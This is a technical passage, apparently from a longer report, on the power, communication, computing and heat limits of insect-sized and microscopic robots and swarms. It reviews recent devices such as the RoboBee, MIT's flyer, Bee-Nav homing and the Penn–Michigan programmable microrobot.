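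If a flyer shrinks in proportion, the top of the fraction falls as L^4.5 and the bottom as L, so the power falls as L^3.5. The energy in the battery falls slightly more slowly, as L³, so an ideal flyer a tenth as long would stay up about three times longer. *Development of a Cost-efficient Autonomous MAV for an Unstructured Indoor Environment* (2011) attributes the difficulty of miniaturisation to energy reserves that shrink with the cube of size, but losses that the ideal formula omits must also contribute, since the power needed shrinks even faster.

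The Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter common in research, has four propellers 46 millimetres across, according to *NanoBench* (2026). With η at 0.6, the formula gives 1.8 watts for the drone alone and 2.2 watts when it carries a 4.4-gram circuit board for running AI. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the motors of a Crazyflie with such a board drew 7.3 watts, about three times the formula's figure. The motors turn much of the difference into heat.

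Insect-sized flyers lose far more power. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot whose artificial muscles draw 2.04 watts while it hovers. That is about 1.6 watts per gram, roughly seven times the Crazyflie's figure, although the formula predicts that a smaller flyer needs less power per gram. The robot gets its power through a cable. A battery and its electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, for a total of 2.3 to 2.8 grams, but the robot can lift at most 2.4 grams. It also needs 30 percent more lift than its weight to follow a path accurately.

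Motors cause much of the difficulty in powering small robots. Bhushan and Tomlin (2019), in *Design of the First Insect-scale Spinning-wing Robot*, show that if an electromagnetic motor keeps the same speed and the same heat loss per unit of volume, its output falls with the fourth power of its length, faster than its weight does. Their 133-milligram robot draws 60 milliwatts, of which 51 heat the wire of its coil and about 6 are lost to friction and other mechanical effects. Only 2.8 milliwatts, less than 5 percent, reach the air.

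Piezoelectric actuators, which are crystals that bend under a voltage, waste much less energy, but they need about 200 volts and a small battery supplies only a few. The circuits that raise the voltage are heavy and inefficient. According to Bhushan and Tomlin, these circuits make up 100 of the 190 milligrams of RoboFly, an insect-sized flying robot, and use most of its 300 milliwatts of power.

Insects show that these limits are not laws of nature. *Miniature insect flight* (2023) calculates that a 0.0024-milligram beetle needs almost the same power per gram to hover as a hawkmoth. Fruit-fly muscle is about 17 percent efficient, roughly ten times as efficient as the actuator in *Design of the first sub-milligram flapping wing aerial vehicle* (2019). To build small flying robots, engineers mainly need better actuators and power circuits.

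For now, moving on the ground takes much less power than flying. *An Insect-scale Self-sufficient Rolling Microrobot* (Bhushan and Tomlin, 2019) describes a robot that weighs about as much as their flyer and rolls at 27 millimetres a second on 2.5 milliwatts, a twenty-fourth of the flyer's power. A swarm that mostly crawls or perches could therefore work far longer than one that flies, but it would cover less ground and rubble would stop it more easily.

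### Swimming without momentum

The Reynolds number compares a moving body's momentum with the stickiness of the fluid around it:

Re = ρvL/μ

where ρ is the fluid's density, v the body's speed, L its length and μ the fluid's viscosity. The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot is 340 micrometres long and swims at 3 to 5 micrometres a second. In water, with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds, its Reynolds number is about 0.001. A human swimmer's is around two million.

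At such low values, the water stops a body almost as soon as the push ends. If the robot's drive cut out, it would coast for less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Flapping a stiff fin back and forth would not move it forward, because each stroke would exactly reverse the movement from the one before, so bacteria turn corkscrew tails instead. The microrobot has no moving parts. It passes a current between electrodes on its body, which sets the ions in the surrounding liquid moving, and the liquid carries the robot along.

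Propulsion takes about 60 of the robot's 100 nanowatts. Overcoming drag at its swimming speed takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, less than a billionth as much, by the usual formula for a sphere of similar size. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that better circuits could make the robot about ten times faster, and drag would still be far from limiting its speed.

Distance is a harder problem, because at 4 micrometres a second the robot would take almost three days to swim a metre. For a much smaller swimmer with a corkscrew tail, *Hydrodynamics of robotic micro-swimmers in confinement* gives almost 17 days per metre in glycerol, a thick syrup. The trip would need 1.15 megajoules for every litre of the swimmer's volume, slightly more than current materials can store. In water it would need a thousand times less energy, which a battery could supply, but swimmers this slow would still need a current,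 such as blood flow, to carry them far.

### Sending messages from a very small body

A radio antenna works best when it is about half as long as the waves it sends. At 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency of Wi-Fi and many drone radios, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so a nano-drone can carry a reasonable antenna and a microrobot cannot. How well a short straight antenna turns current into radio waves depends on its radiation resistance:

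R = 20π²(l/λ)² ohms

where l is its length and λ the wavelength. For an antenna 0.3 millimetres long, R is about 0.001 ohms, compared with about 73 for a half-wave antenna. If the wire and tuning circuit have a resistance of one ohm, they turn 99.9 percent of the power into heat. Even without losses, the Chu limit, a standard bound on small antennas, would restrict this one to a band roughly a kilohertz wide, which leaves little room for data. Waves short enough to suit it have a frequency of about 500 gigahertz. Circuits that generate them need far more than 100 nanowatts, and water absorbs such waves within a fraction of a millimetre.

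Light avoids the antenna problem because its waves are much shorter than the robot. The Pennsylvania and Michigan team program their robots with flashes from a lamp, which can deliver data faster than such a small processor can use it. Replying is harder, and the robot sends a temperature reading by moving in a pattern that a camera decodes. The robots have no direct link with one another. Light also needs a clear path, which it has in a glass dish but not deep inside a body or a pile of rubble.

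Sound travels further through water and flesh. A sound wave about as long as the robot has a frequency of around 5 megahertz in water, and flesh absorbs roughly half its power with each centimetre. Such a signal could carry thousands of bits a second over a few centimetres if the robot had enough power to send it. Sound can also deliver energy, but *Acoustic Power Management by Swarms of Microscopic Robots* (2021) reports that robots in the lungs would receive little. They would have to store some energy beforehand, and the store could fill much of their volume.

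Chemical signals need the least equipment and are by far the slowest. A molecule diffusing through still water takes about x²/(6D) to travel a distance x, where D is its diffusion coefficient, about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for small molecules. Such a molecule crosses a tenth of a millimetre in about two seconds and a centimetre in nearly five hours. A group of microrobots could use chemicals to mark a place or raise an alarm nearby, as ants do, but not to work through a calculation together.

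Nano-drones have radios, but they share bandwidth. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) reports that 20 drones building a joint map exchange about 64 kilobits a second, enough to saturate standard radios. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (Janzen, Maselli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the capacity available to each robot can change abruptly as a swarm bunches up. It adds that a bigger radio or battery changes how the robot moves, which changes which robots can receive each other's signals.

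### How much thinking a power budget buys

A language model with a billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, is small by current standards. To write each token, which is a word or piece of a word, it performs about two billion arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that one operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 150 femtojoules. The arithmetic for one token therefore uses about 0.3 millijoules.

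If a microrobot used all of its 100 nanowatts for the arithmetic, it could do about 670,000 operations a second and would need 50 minutes per token. But the chip must also fetch every parameter from memory for each token, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from ordinary memory chips takes about 5 picojoules per bit. At eight bits per parameter, fetching takes 40 millijoules per token, more than a hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic. Including both, the microrobot would need 4.7 days per token, or about two months for a short sentence.

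The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot also could not store the model, which takes up a gigabyte. The robot has roughly 500 bits of memory, so one copy would fill the memory of 16 million robots. Dense modern memory leaks too much current for a robot with so little power, so the team used an older manufacturing process with larger transistors that leak less. They estimate that a newer process could give each robot almost 100 times as much memory, if engineers can keep the leakage down.

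A nano-drone is much closer to running such a model. Zango and Lan put the electronics' share of its power at 5 to 15 percent, or about 100 to 200 milliwatts. At 100 milliwatts, the same calculation gives 2.5 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for occasional planning. Memory is again the obstacle, since the AI board that Niculescu and colleagues used has 8 megabytes of working memory and 64 megabytes of slower storage. More memory adds weight, which shortens the drone's flight more than the extra electricity use does. According to Zango and Lan, the AI board adds about 1.5 percent to the drone's power use but cuts its flight time by 22 percent, from 440 seconds to 340.

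The calculation is also optimistic. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2, the model that used the least energy, needed at least 6.2 joules per answer on a multiple-choice test when run on a small commercial computer. Supplying that much energy takes about a minute at 100 milliwatts and almost two years at 100 nanowatts.

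Nano-drones today can run only simpler models. The AI board on Niculescu and colleagues' Crazyflie used at most 1.64 percent of the drone's power, or about 125 milliwatts. It ran a small neural network on up to 19 camera images a second. For each image, the network produced only two numbers, the probability of a collision and a steering angle. With these, the drone flew 110 metres indoors in 56 seconds and stopped 42 centimetres short of an obstacle that appeared 1.5 metres ahead, but it could not decide where to go. The original version of this network needed about 80 million operations per image, a twenty-fifth of what the language model needs for one token.

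A million microrobots together have 100 milliwatts, the same as the nano-drone has for computing, so in theory they could also produce 2.5 tokens a second if they could share work as easily as the parts of one chip. But their combined memory is only 62 megabytes, a sixteenth of what the model needs.

Even with enough memory, the robots would have to keep exchanging results. Suppose each robot holds about 1,000 parameters, arranged as a block of 32 by 32. For every token, it must receive 32 numbers and pass on 32, or 512 bits in total. A Bluetooth-type radio uses about 10 nanojoules per bit, so the messages for a single token would use up each robot's entire power budget for 51 seconds, leaving no power for swimming. The swarm would use about five joules on these messages, over 100 times the energy needed for the computing itself. This estimate also assumes radios far too large for a microrobot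 to carry.

With wired connections, the robots would have enough energy for the exchange. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending a bit between chips takes 1 to 10 picojoules, at least a thousand times less than by radio. *Distributed Inference with Minimal Off-Chip Traffic for Transformers on Low-Power MCUs* (2024) reports simulations of a small language model split across as many as 64 low-power chips, with wired links that use 100 picojoules per byte. Microrobots could split a model in a similar way if they pressed together so that their electrical contacts touched. But they would then form a computer in one place, which someone could find and destroy like any other.

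### Specialised chips and smaller models

Most recent progress has come from moving less data. One method trains models whose parameters can only be −1, 0 or +1. Each parameter then needs about 1.6 bits instead of eight, and multiplication becomes addition or subtraction. *A 4.69mW LLM Processor with Binary/Ternary Weights for Billion-Parameter Llama Model* (Kim, 2025) describes a chip for such models. The chip uses 4.69 milliwatts, which is less than a twentieth of a nano-drone's power budget for computing but 47,000 times a microrobot's entire power budget. A billion such parameters fill about 200 megabytes, and reading them from ordinary memory takes about 8 millijoules per token.

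Another method is to use a model small enough to fit on the chip. Scherer, Macan and colleagues (2024), in *Deeploy*, ran a language model on a microcontroller, a small one-chip computer, without any external memory. They measured 0.49 millijoules per token at 340 tokens a second. The model occupied about half a megabyte and was trained on simple children's stories. It had about two thousand times fewer parameters than the billion-parameter model and is unsuited to tasks such as planning a rescue.

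| Model | Energy per token | With 100 nanowatts | With 100 milliwatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion 8-bit parameters (estimate) | 40 mJ | 4.7 days per token | 2.5 tokens a second |
| One billion three-valued parameters (estimate) | 8 mJ | 23 hours per token | 12 tokens a second |
| About half a million parameters (measured by Scherer and colleagues) | 0.49 mJ | 82 minutes per token | 204 tokens a second |

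The estimates look optimistic next to the measured row, where the chip used about 24 times as much energy per parameter as estimated for the 8-bit model, partly because it spent some 40 percent of its time moving data. At that energy use per parameter, a billion-parameter model would take about ten seconds per token on the nano-drone and 111 days on the microrobot. Better chips may soon let nano-drones run language models slowly, but a microrobot would need an improvement of many thousandfold.

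Engineers have saved more power on narrow tasks. Zango and Lan describe Navion, a chip that tracks a drone's position from its cameras and motion sensors and does little else. It uses 24 milliwatts at full speed and about 2 milliwatts at ordinary frame rates. For insect-sized robots, Hsiao and colleagues built a sensing and control package that weighs 244 milligrams and draws 120 milliwatts. The one in *TinySense* (2025) weighs 78 milligrams and draws 15 milliwatts, partly because it uses a pressure sensor instead of a laser rangefinder. These chips resemble Lem's artificial instinct, since they use little power by doing only what a designer chose in advance.

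### The honeybee brain and the Landauer limit

A honeybee's brain shows how much more efficient computing hardware could be. It has between half a million and a million neurons in about a cubic millimetre. The human brain uses around 20 watts in 1.2 litres, so a bee's brain would use about 17 microwatts if it used the same power per unit of volume. This is only a rough estimate, because insect neurons may use energy at a different rate. But even ten times that figure would be a small fraction of the power the nano-drone has for computing, and the bee can navigate, learn, recognise flowers and help choose a home.

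The bee's advantage is efficiency, since its brain has about as much power for its size as the microrobot. The microrobot uses 100 nanowatts in 0.0036 cubic millimetres, or 28 microwatts per cubic millimetre, slightly more than the estimate for brain tissue. A bee's brain may have a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each carries between one and ten signals a second, each signal uses roughly 2 to 17 femtojoules. That is about 10 to 100 times less energy than one 16-bit operation on a chip, and thousands of times less than the operation plus fetching a parameter from memory. The brain avoids this fetching because each synapse stores its own setting.

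Size sets a limit that better hardware might not remove. The bee's brain is about 280 times the volume of the whole microrobot. At the same density, the robot's body would hold only two or three thousand neurons, even if solar cells and electrodes took up no space. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, according to Hsiao and colleagues. Copying nature perfectly might therefore give a bee's abilities to a robot the size of a bee, but probably not to one the size of a single-celled organism. The bee's brain is also not evidence that a cubic millimetre can hold general intelligence, since a bee cannot do most of what people want from AI.

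The minimum energy set by physics is much lower. Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased 30 bits, the arithmetic for one token of the billion-parameter model would take about 0.17 nanojoules, and a microrobot with 100 nanowatts could produce nearly 600 tokens a second. This minimum does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

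Conventional chips will not get close to that floor because they need a wide margin of energy to store bits reliably and use more in wiring and leakage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the technology behind nearly all of today's chips can become about 200 times more energy-efficient, reaching some 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, though the true ceiling could be several times higher or lower. At that efficiency, the microrobot could do the arithmetic for one token in about four seconds. The energy needed to read the parameters would also have to fall by a factor of almost 100,000 to match that used for the arithmetic. Researchers have proposed molecular computers to narrow the remaining gap. Physics does not rule out a swarm of microrobots that reasons in language, but current engineering cannot produce one.

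### Heat, lifetime and recharging

Small robots cool easily because they have a large surface area for their volume. A lone microrobot releasing 100 nanowatts in still water warms its surface by only about 0.00014 degrees. The lamp that powers it heats it more, because its solar cells convert only about a tenth of the light into electricity.

Heat becomes a problem when many robots gather. A million microrobots packed into a solid ball would be about two centimetres across, and in still water the ball's surface would warm by about 1.4 degrees. A ball of a billion would be ten times wider and release a thousand times the heat, enough to boil the water unless currents carried the heat away. If the robots were powered by light, those below the surface of the ball would get none. Robots can pool their computing most efficiently in a dense cluster, but that arrangement is also the hardest to power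 and cool.

Robots inside the body might burn sugar with oxygen from the blood. The theoretical study *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (2009) considers a ring of 200 robots that uses a tenth of its volume to store oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. That reserve would cover only interruptions of a few seconds, so the robots would need a continuous supply and compete for it with the surrounding tissue.

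The Pennsylvania and Michigan robots work for months because they have no battery to wear out, but they stop when the light goes out. They need at least 200 watts of light per square metre. Strong sunlight supplies several times that amount, while ordinary indoor lighting supplies far less.

Sunlight could partly power larger flyers like those on Lem's Regis III. A square centimetre of good solar cell yields about 20 milliwatts in full sun, a third of what Bhushan and Tomlin's 133-milligram robot needs to hover. If the cell and a battery weighed nothing, the robot could fly for about 20 minutes of every hour around noon, but it would have to sit still for the rest of the hour and all night.

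Nano-drones depend on chargers. A Crazyflie flies for about seven minutes, and if recharging takes 40, only about one drone in seven can be in the air at any time. Keeping 100 aloft takes about 670 drones, along with chargers and a way for the drones to land on them without help. This adds to the cost of the swarm, but it also means that cutting power to the chargers would ground every drone within minutes, even if none obeyed an order to land.

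## Insect-sized and microscopic robots built so far

A flying robot needs power, sensors, a computer to keep it steady, a way to find its route, and a goal. People have always set the goal, and no insect-sized flyer has yet carried the other four together. Since 2013 engineers have moved these functions on board one or two at a time, leaving the rest to equipment in the laboratory. The microrobot from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan is more self-contained because it senses and chooses how to move without outside help, but it works under a lamp in a dish of prepared water.

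### The RoboBee

The RoboBee grew out of a robotic fly that Robert Wood built at Harvard University. The fly received its power and commands through a wire. According to Harvard Magazine, 12 lead researchers then divided the work on a robotic bee into body, brain and colony. Piezoelectric crystals drive the RoboBee's wings by bending slightly, and a chain of tiny folds acts as levers to amplify this motion. The team cut each robot by laser from alternating layers of stiff carbon fibre and soft polymer. The sheet can bend wherever only polymer remains, so the flat parts fold up into a body. This method suits mass production better than assembling gears and bearings.

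In 2013 the RoboBee made a controlled flight while attached to a wire. According to Hindustan Times' *Lighter than a paperclip*, the insect-sized flyers of the following decade flew blind because they could not lift the electronics they needed. They relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room measure a robot's position many times a second. An outside computer used these measurements to calculate the next wing commands. Hsiao and colleagues point out that this confines most such robots to a space less than half a metre on each side.

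To remove the wire, the team had to convert a battery's 3.7 volts to as much as 300 volts for the wings and just under one volt for the custom processor. By 2017 it had circuits for both conversions but was still working on a battery light enough for the robot to carry. The researchers also considered solar power, but running on it alone would have required 30 percent more light than reaches the ground. To save energy, they developed a pad that clings to a surface when a small current passes through it, so a robot could rest on a wall or under a leaf.

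Robots powered by light flew without a wire in 2018 and 2019. Engineers at the University of Washington used a laser to power the 190-milligram RoboFly as it lifted off the ground. The following year, the Harvard group flew a RoboBee with lightweight solar cells under an intense lamp. Both flights were short, and neither robot could navigate on its own. Each would also lose power outside the beam.

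### Longer and faster flights at MIT

Kevin Chen's group at MIT uses soft artificial muscles that deform under voltage instead of crystals. In January 2025, MIT News quoted Chen as saying that a new version, with less strain on its wing hinges, had flown 100 times longer than anyone else in the field had managed. The robot still drew its power through a wire, so the record shows how long the muscles and hinges last but not how long the robot could fly on a battery.

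The robot became more agile in December 2025, when a new controller replaced one that a person had tuned by hand. Chen's group and Jonathan How's group, which works on aeronautical engineering at MIT, started from a controller that uses a mathematical model to predict how the robot will respond. It needed too much computing to run during a flight, so they used deep learning to produce a faster one. The New Indian Express' *An aerial microbot that can fly as fast as a bumblebee* reports that speed rose by about 450 percent and acceleration by about 250 percent over the group's previous best. The robot, four centimetres across, completed ten somersaults in 11 seconds. According to MIT News, it also made sharp turns in gusts of 1.6 metres a second, a light breeze at most. Cameras outside the robot still tracked its every movement.

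### The MIT flyer that carries its own sensors and computer

In 2026 the same laboratory presented a robot that could lift its own electronics. Hsiao and colleagues made the artificial muscles 50% longer, which raised the lift of each of the four wing modules from 410 to 600 milligrams. The robot is the 1.29-gram flyer whose wings need two watts of power, supplied by cable. It carries a 244-milligram electronics package.

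The heaviest sensor, at 90 milligrams, measures sideways speed by tracking how the ground moves past. A 14-milligram sensor measures rotation and acceleration, and a 13-milligram laser rangefinder measures height. The processor weighs 7 milligrams. Circuit boards, supports and other parts make up almost half of the package's weight, so lighter sensors alone would not make it much lighter.

The robot tips over so quickly that it must correct itself hundreds of times a second. Its software estimates orientation first, then height, then sideways speed, using each result in the next step, which takes far less computing than estimating everything together. Discover Magazine reports that the robot flew better with continuous rough estimates than with slower, more accurate ones. The robot can't measure its position directly, so it calculates it by adding up its sideways speed over time. The error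 grows by around half a centimetre per second, and would reach about 30 centimetres after a minute if that rate continued.

In most of the test flights, the robot used its own sensors while a desktop computer did the calculations. It hovered for 12 seconds at a time, five times at a height of 5 centimetres and five times at 10 centimetres. In the flights the researchers describe in detail, its average sideways errors were 3.2 centimetres at the lower height and 3.7 centimetres at the higher one. It also flew between two points 40 centimetres apart, traced a figure of eight and flew in a circle, three times each. The circle gave the largest error, about 6 centimetres.

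The researchers then installed the processor and removed the four wires that had linked the sensors to outside computers. The robot hovered for 10 seconds with an average sideways error of 2.2 centimetres. In a second, 7-second flight, it moved between two points 30 centimetres apart with about the same error. Its top speed was 20 centimetres a second, compared with 68 in a similar test with the desktop computer. The team used cameras only to check the results afterwards. The evidence that the robot can sense and compute for itself comes from these short flights. The controller used about a quarter of one of the processor's two cores.

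The desktop computer did the calculating for the sunflower landing, which featured in much of the publicity. An operator with a joystick guided the robot along a 1.2-metre route through plants in 30 seconds, choosing the path, raising the robot before it reached the flower and landing it on top. The robot kept itself stable and, when its rangefinder detected a curved obstacle below, climbed over it without a command. In a second flight, lasting 15 seconds, it also adjusted its height to the flower by itself. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT's tiny flying robot carries onboard sensors and computing for flight stabilization* notes that the robot did not identify the flower or transfer any pollen.

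News reports tended to merge these tests. The headline of Infobae's *El MIT crea el primer microrobot volador con sensores y computadora propios* (2026), for example, describes a robot with its own sensors and computer that can operate outside the laboratory. In the tests, the robot flew with its onboard computer only in front of the motion-capture cameras, and it used an outside computer when it flew beyond them.

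Chen called the robot "the first demonstration of an aerial microrobot that is sensory and compute autonomous". The claim is fair at this size, since the smallest earlier flyer with all its sensing and computing on board was an 18-gram quadcopter, about 14 times as heavy. Somewhat larger robots can already carry a battery too. *AirPulse*, the robot in *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026), flies untethered with its battery, sensors and computer on board. Its design also allows for a radio receiver so that a person can override it. A 26-gram robot can easily carry such a receiver, but on a 1.29-gram robot it would use lift that the sensors also need.

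Hsiao and colleagues expect that carrying a battery and its electronics would require a robot 15 to 35 percent larger. They also want to add a camera and a program that plans the route. The joystick operator's commands suggest that the program would need to update only once or twice a second, and the team thinks the present processor could manage that. If so, the need for onboard power will delay this kind of robot longer than computing will.

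### Bee-Nav and the way home

A robot that works away from its charger has to find its way back. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a system that lets a drone do this with very little memory. Bee-Nav copies the short flights that a honeybee makes around the hive before it first leaves to forage.

During its own learning flight, the drone keeps track of its position through path integration, which means adding up the distances and directions it has travelled. A camera takes pictures in every direction, and a small neural network learns to estimate the direction and distance home from a picture. The drone then flies off on its task and heads straight back, again by path integration. By then its position estimate has drifted, so it will probably miss home. If it arrives anywhere within the area it learned,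 the network guides it the rest of the way.

In simulations with the real drone's level of drift, this area needed to cover only 3.84 percent of the total flight area to catch 99 percent of returns, or 0.24 percent with a good compass. The network can therefore be very small. One version takes up 3.4 kilobytes and the other 42.3 kilobytes, whereas a detailed map of even a modest area takes hundreds of megabytes.

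When the researchers tested the network alone in a ten-by-ten-metre indoor arena, the drone came within half a metre of home on all 48 flights. When they tested the whole system, the drone always got home after outward flights of 30 to 110 metres, indoors and outdoors. After outward flights of 200 metres or more over a large open field, it got home in four of five tests in light wind and two of four in strong wind. Wind tilted the camera, and glare from the sun disrupted the network. The longest outward flight covered about 600 metres, but its route was so winding that the return was only 150 metres.

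These are good results for so little memory, but the figures based on only a few flights are uncertain. A drone with a true success rate of 50 percent would have a 19 percent chance of getting home on at least four of five flights. The researchers also had to place objects on the open field as landmarks. Bee-Nav handles only one home location, and the drone doesn't yet recognise a charging station or land on it precisely.

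MAVLab, the Delft University of Technology laboratory that led the work, says in its statement *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* that the method lets "even very small robots" travel far and return. The experiments used a larger drone, which carried a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer about the size of a bank card. In most tests a laptop trained the network after the learning flight, though the drone's own computer also trained it successfully in the indoor arena. Ou and colleagues think the finished network, which takes up 42 kilobytes, could run on a microcontroller like those in smaller robots, but a robot would also need memory and power to process the camera's pictures.

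One referee in the *Peer Review File* called the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". Earlier robots had used path integration and visual homing separately, and the main advance was making them work together over long distances. For swarms, the result supports part of Lem's case for artificial instinct, because the drone needed only a few kilobytes and a good procedure for a task that seemed to need a detailed map. However, the drone can use what it has learned only to return home.

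### Insects that carry electronics

Another way around the power problem is to use a living insect as the vehicle. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in 2025, rescue teams sent a small group of cockroaches with infrared cameras into the rubble to look for survivors, Discover Magazine reports. Hsiao and colleagues write that the insects moved through the debris. Neither account mentions the insects finding anyone.

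Engineers usually steer such an insect with electrodes on its antennae or abdomen. A weak pulse to one antenna imitates contact with an obstacle on that side, so the insect turns the other way. The operator only has to suggest a direction, because the insect's nervous system handles balance, footing and small obstacles.

Using a living insect saves a lot of weight and power because movement takes up most of both in a small robot. In the MIT flyer, the wing muscles and their structure account for 81 percent of the weight and 94 percent of the power. An insect powers its own movement with food, so a battery has to run only the camera, the radio and the electrodes. That can still be a heavy load for the battery, since cameras and radios use as much power on an insect as on a robot.

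The disadvantages also come from using live insects. Insects differ from one another, so a factory cannot turn out identical copies, and they get used to repeated pulses and sometimes ignore them. Switching off the electronics stops the camera and the steering, but the cockroach keeps walking. This hardly matters in a search through rubble, but if somebody had fitted the insect with a harmful payload, it would still be carrying that payload around after the electronics were switched off.

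### The Pennsylvania and Michigan microrobot

In December 2025, Lassiter and colleagues described in Science Robotics a microrobot they had built that is about the size of a single-celled paramecium. It has sensing, programmable computing and motion control on board. The smallest earlier robots with all three were a millimetre or more across and had about ten thousand times its volume.

Solar cells take up most of the robot's upper surface. A diagram from Michigan Engineering's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* shows that a square processor, a temperature sensor on each side and four electrodes for swimming sit between the cells. Some of the solar cells also receive messages.

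The robot's memory holds a program of up to 32 instructions, each 11 bits long, and 16 numbers of 8 bits. It can work with four more 8-bit numbers at a time, which brings the total to 512 bits. A normal processor would need dozens of instructions to measure the temperature or make a movement, so the Michigan team built each of these actions into the chip as a single instruction. One instruction repeats a movement a chosen number of times, another measures the temperature and a third transmits a number. The rest do simple arithmetic, compare numbers and jump to another line of the program. This makes the robot a simple computer that researchers can reprogram for new tasks after it leaves the factory.

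The researchers program the robot with two lamps, a blue one for power and a yellow-green one for messages. The robot ignores flickering light until it receives a passcode, which is a certain sequence of flashes. It stores the flashes that follow as its new program. One passcode works on every robot in the dish, and another works only on robots of a given type. In one test, two robots in the same dish followed different sets of commands. Because the robot's memory is so small, they send a setup program first and then replace it with the program for the task.

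The passcode protects against accidental reprogramming, but anyone who knew it and had a suitable lamp could presumably reprogram the robots. A legitimate operator can also use light to send every robot a new program at once, or turn the light off to stop them.

Each of the four swimming electrodes can be positive or negative, which gives 16 combinations. Two produce no movement because all the electrodes have the same voltage. The other 14 make the robot travel straight, curve or turn on the spot. It turns at only 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a second, so a full rotation takes 20 minutes to an hour.

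Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) reports speeds of up to one body length per second. That would be around 340 micrometres a second, roughly 70 to 110 times the 3 to 5 micrometres a second that Lassiter and colleagues measured in their preprint. The higher figure probably comes from a companion study of the propulsion system, which the university's statement also covers. In earlier work, robots of similar size reached nearly a millimetre a second at higher voltages, but the preprint's experiments do not show the robot with the computer doing so.

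In one of two tests of the temperature sensor, the researchers put robots in a cold bath and let it warm to room temperature. Each robot measured the temperature, converted the reading to binary, and transmitted it by reversing the voltage on its front right electrodes in a coded rhythm. This produced the wiggles that the camera decoded. The readings agreed with those of an ordinary electronic thermometer in the same bath. Lassiter and colleagues put the resolution at 0.2 degrees Celsius, while Penn Engineering says the sensors detect temperature to within a third of a degree.

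In the other test, the robot had to find warmth. Its program compared each temperature reading with the previous one. The robot swam in an arc if the water had become colder and turned on the spot if it had become warmer. When the researchers cooled the water around it, the robot swam in an arc until it reached a warmer area, then went back to turning. When they reversed the temperature difference, it swam back.

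"Autonomous" here means that after programming, the robot chooses each movement from its own readings and its stored program, without a person or an outside computer steering it. This is a meaningful advance because most microrobots move only when a magnetic field or a beam of ultrasound pushes them. People still supply the energy, the program, the goal and the surroundings. Penn Engineering calls it the first robot of its size "that can actually think", though in the warmth test it chose its movements by comparing two numbers. Lassiter and colleagues acknowledge that simpler microrobots can also follow a gradient, through the chemistry or shape of their materials, but their robot can be reprogrammed to follow a different rule without changing its body.

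### From one demonstration to a working swarm

A swarm designer needs to know how often a robot succeeds, as well as what it can do. The MIT flyer succeeded in all three repeats of each trajectory, but at 95 percent confidence, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The 48 successful homing flights in Delft give an upper limit of about 6 percent, though only for an indoor arena. Even a 6 percent failure rate would be serious for robots that must return to a charger many times a day, because only about 29 percent of them would remain after 20 trips.

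The microrobot depends most on laboratory conditions. It was tested in purified water with a little hydrogen peroxide because it swims fast in that mixture. It slows down as the liquid becomes more electrically conductive, so it would probably be much slower in a patient's salty, conductive body fluids. Lassiter and colleagues suggest a more modest medical use, in which the robots stay in their own dish of water above a tissue sample and measure the sample's heat.

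According to Penn Engineering, the robots can keep swimming for months. The preprint reports that the electrodes last that long and that the robots can still be reprogrammed after several months, but the team kept them in a dark refrigerator at 4 degrees between experiments. Each swimming measurement lasted about half an hour, which is an easier test than months of continuous work.

None of these machines has yet worked as part of a swarm. The RoboBee project's colony team used simulations, small helicopters and Kilobots because there were no finished bees to work with. Justin Werfel, a member of the team, told Harvard Magazine that roboticists have a saying that "simulations are doomed to succeed". The MIT flyer flew alone, and if several flew together, their wires would soon tangle. Penn Engineering says that its microrobots can travel in groups like a school of fish, but Lassiter and colleagues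 programmed them together and otherwise tested them one at a time.

Estimates of the microrobot's cost vary. Both universities say that the robots cost a penny each, though a Michigan Engineering caption gives the cost as "under a dollar". In their methods section, Lassiter and colleagues estimate that the robots they made cost less than a dollar each, and they consider a penny realistic only for commercial production. Even a dollar seems low given their own figures. They paid around $10,000 per square millimetre of chip area and received roughly 100 copies for that price. Each robot covers 0.071 square millimetres, so it would cost about $7. Just over half survive the last steps of manufacture, which could raise the cost of a working robot to almost $14, before labour and equipment.

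Mass production would certainly lower the price, since most of the cost of a small batch is preparing the factory. A million robots would cost $10,000 at a penny each, and $7 million at the $7 each implied by the prototype. Lem and Flynn both assumed that small machines would be cheap enough to throw away, which is plausible for the microrobot but not yet demonstrated.

### What each machine carried

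In the table, "outside" means that equipment off the robot did the work.

| Machine | Size or mass | Power | Sensing | Computing | Navigation | Goal set by | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBee, 2013 | Bee-sized | Wire | Outside cameras | Outside | Outside | Researchers | No battery to run down |
| RoboBee, 2019 | Bee-sized | Solar cells under an intense lamp | None on board | Drive electronics only | None | Researchers | Brief flights |
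| MIT flyer with onboard computer | 1.29 g | Wire | On board | On board | On board, between set points | Researchers | Tests of 7 and 10 seconds |
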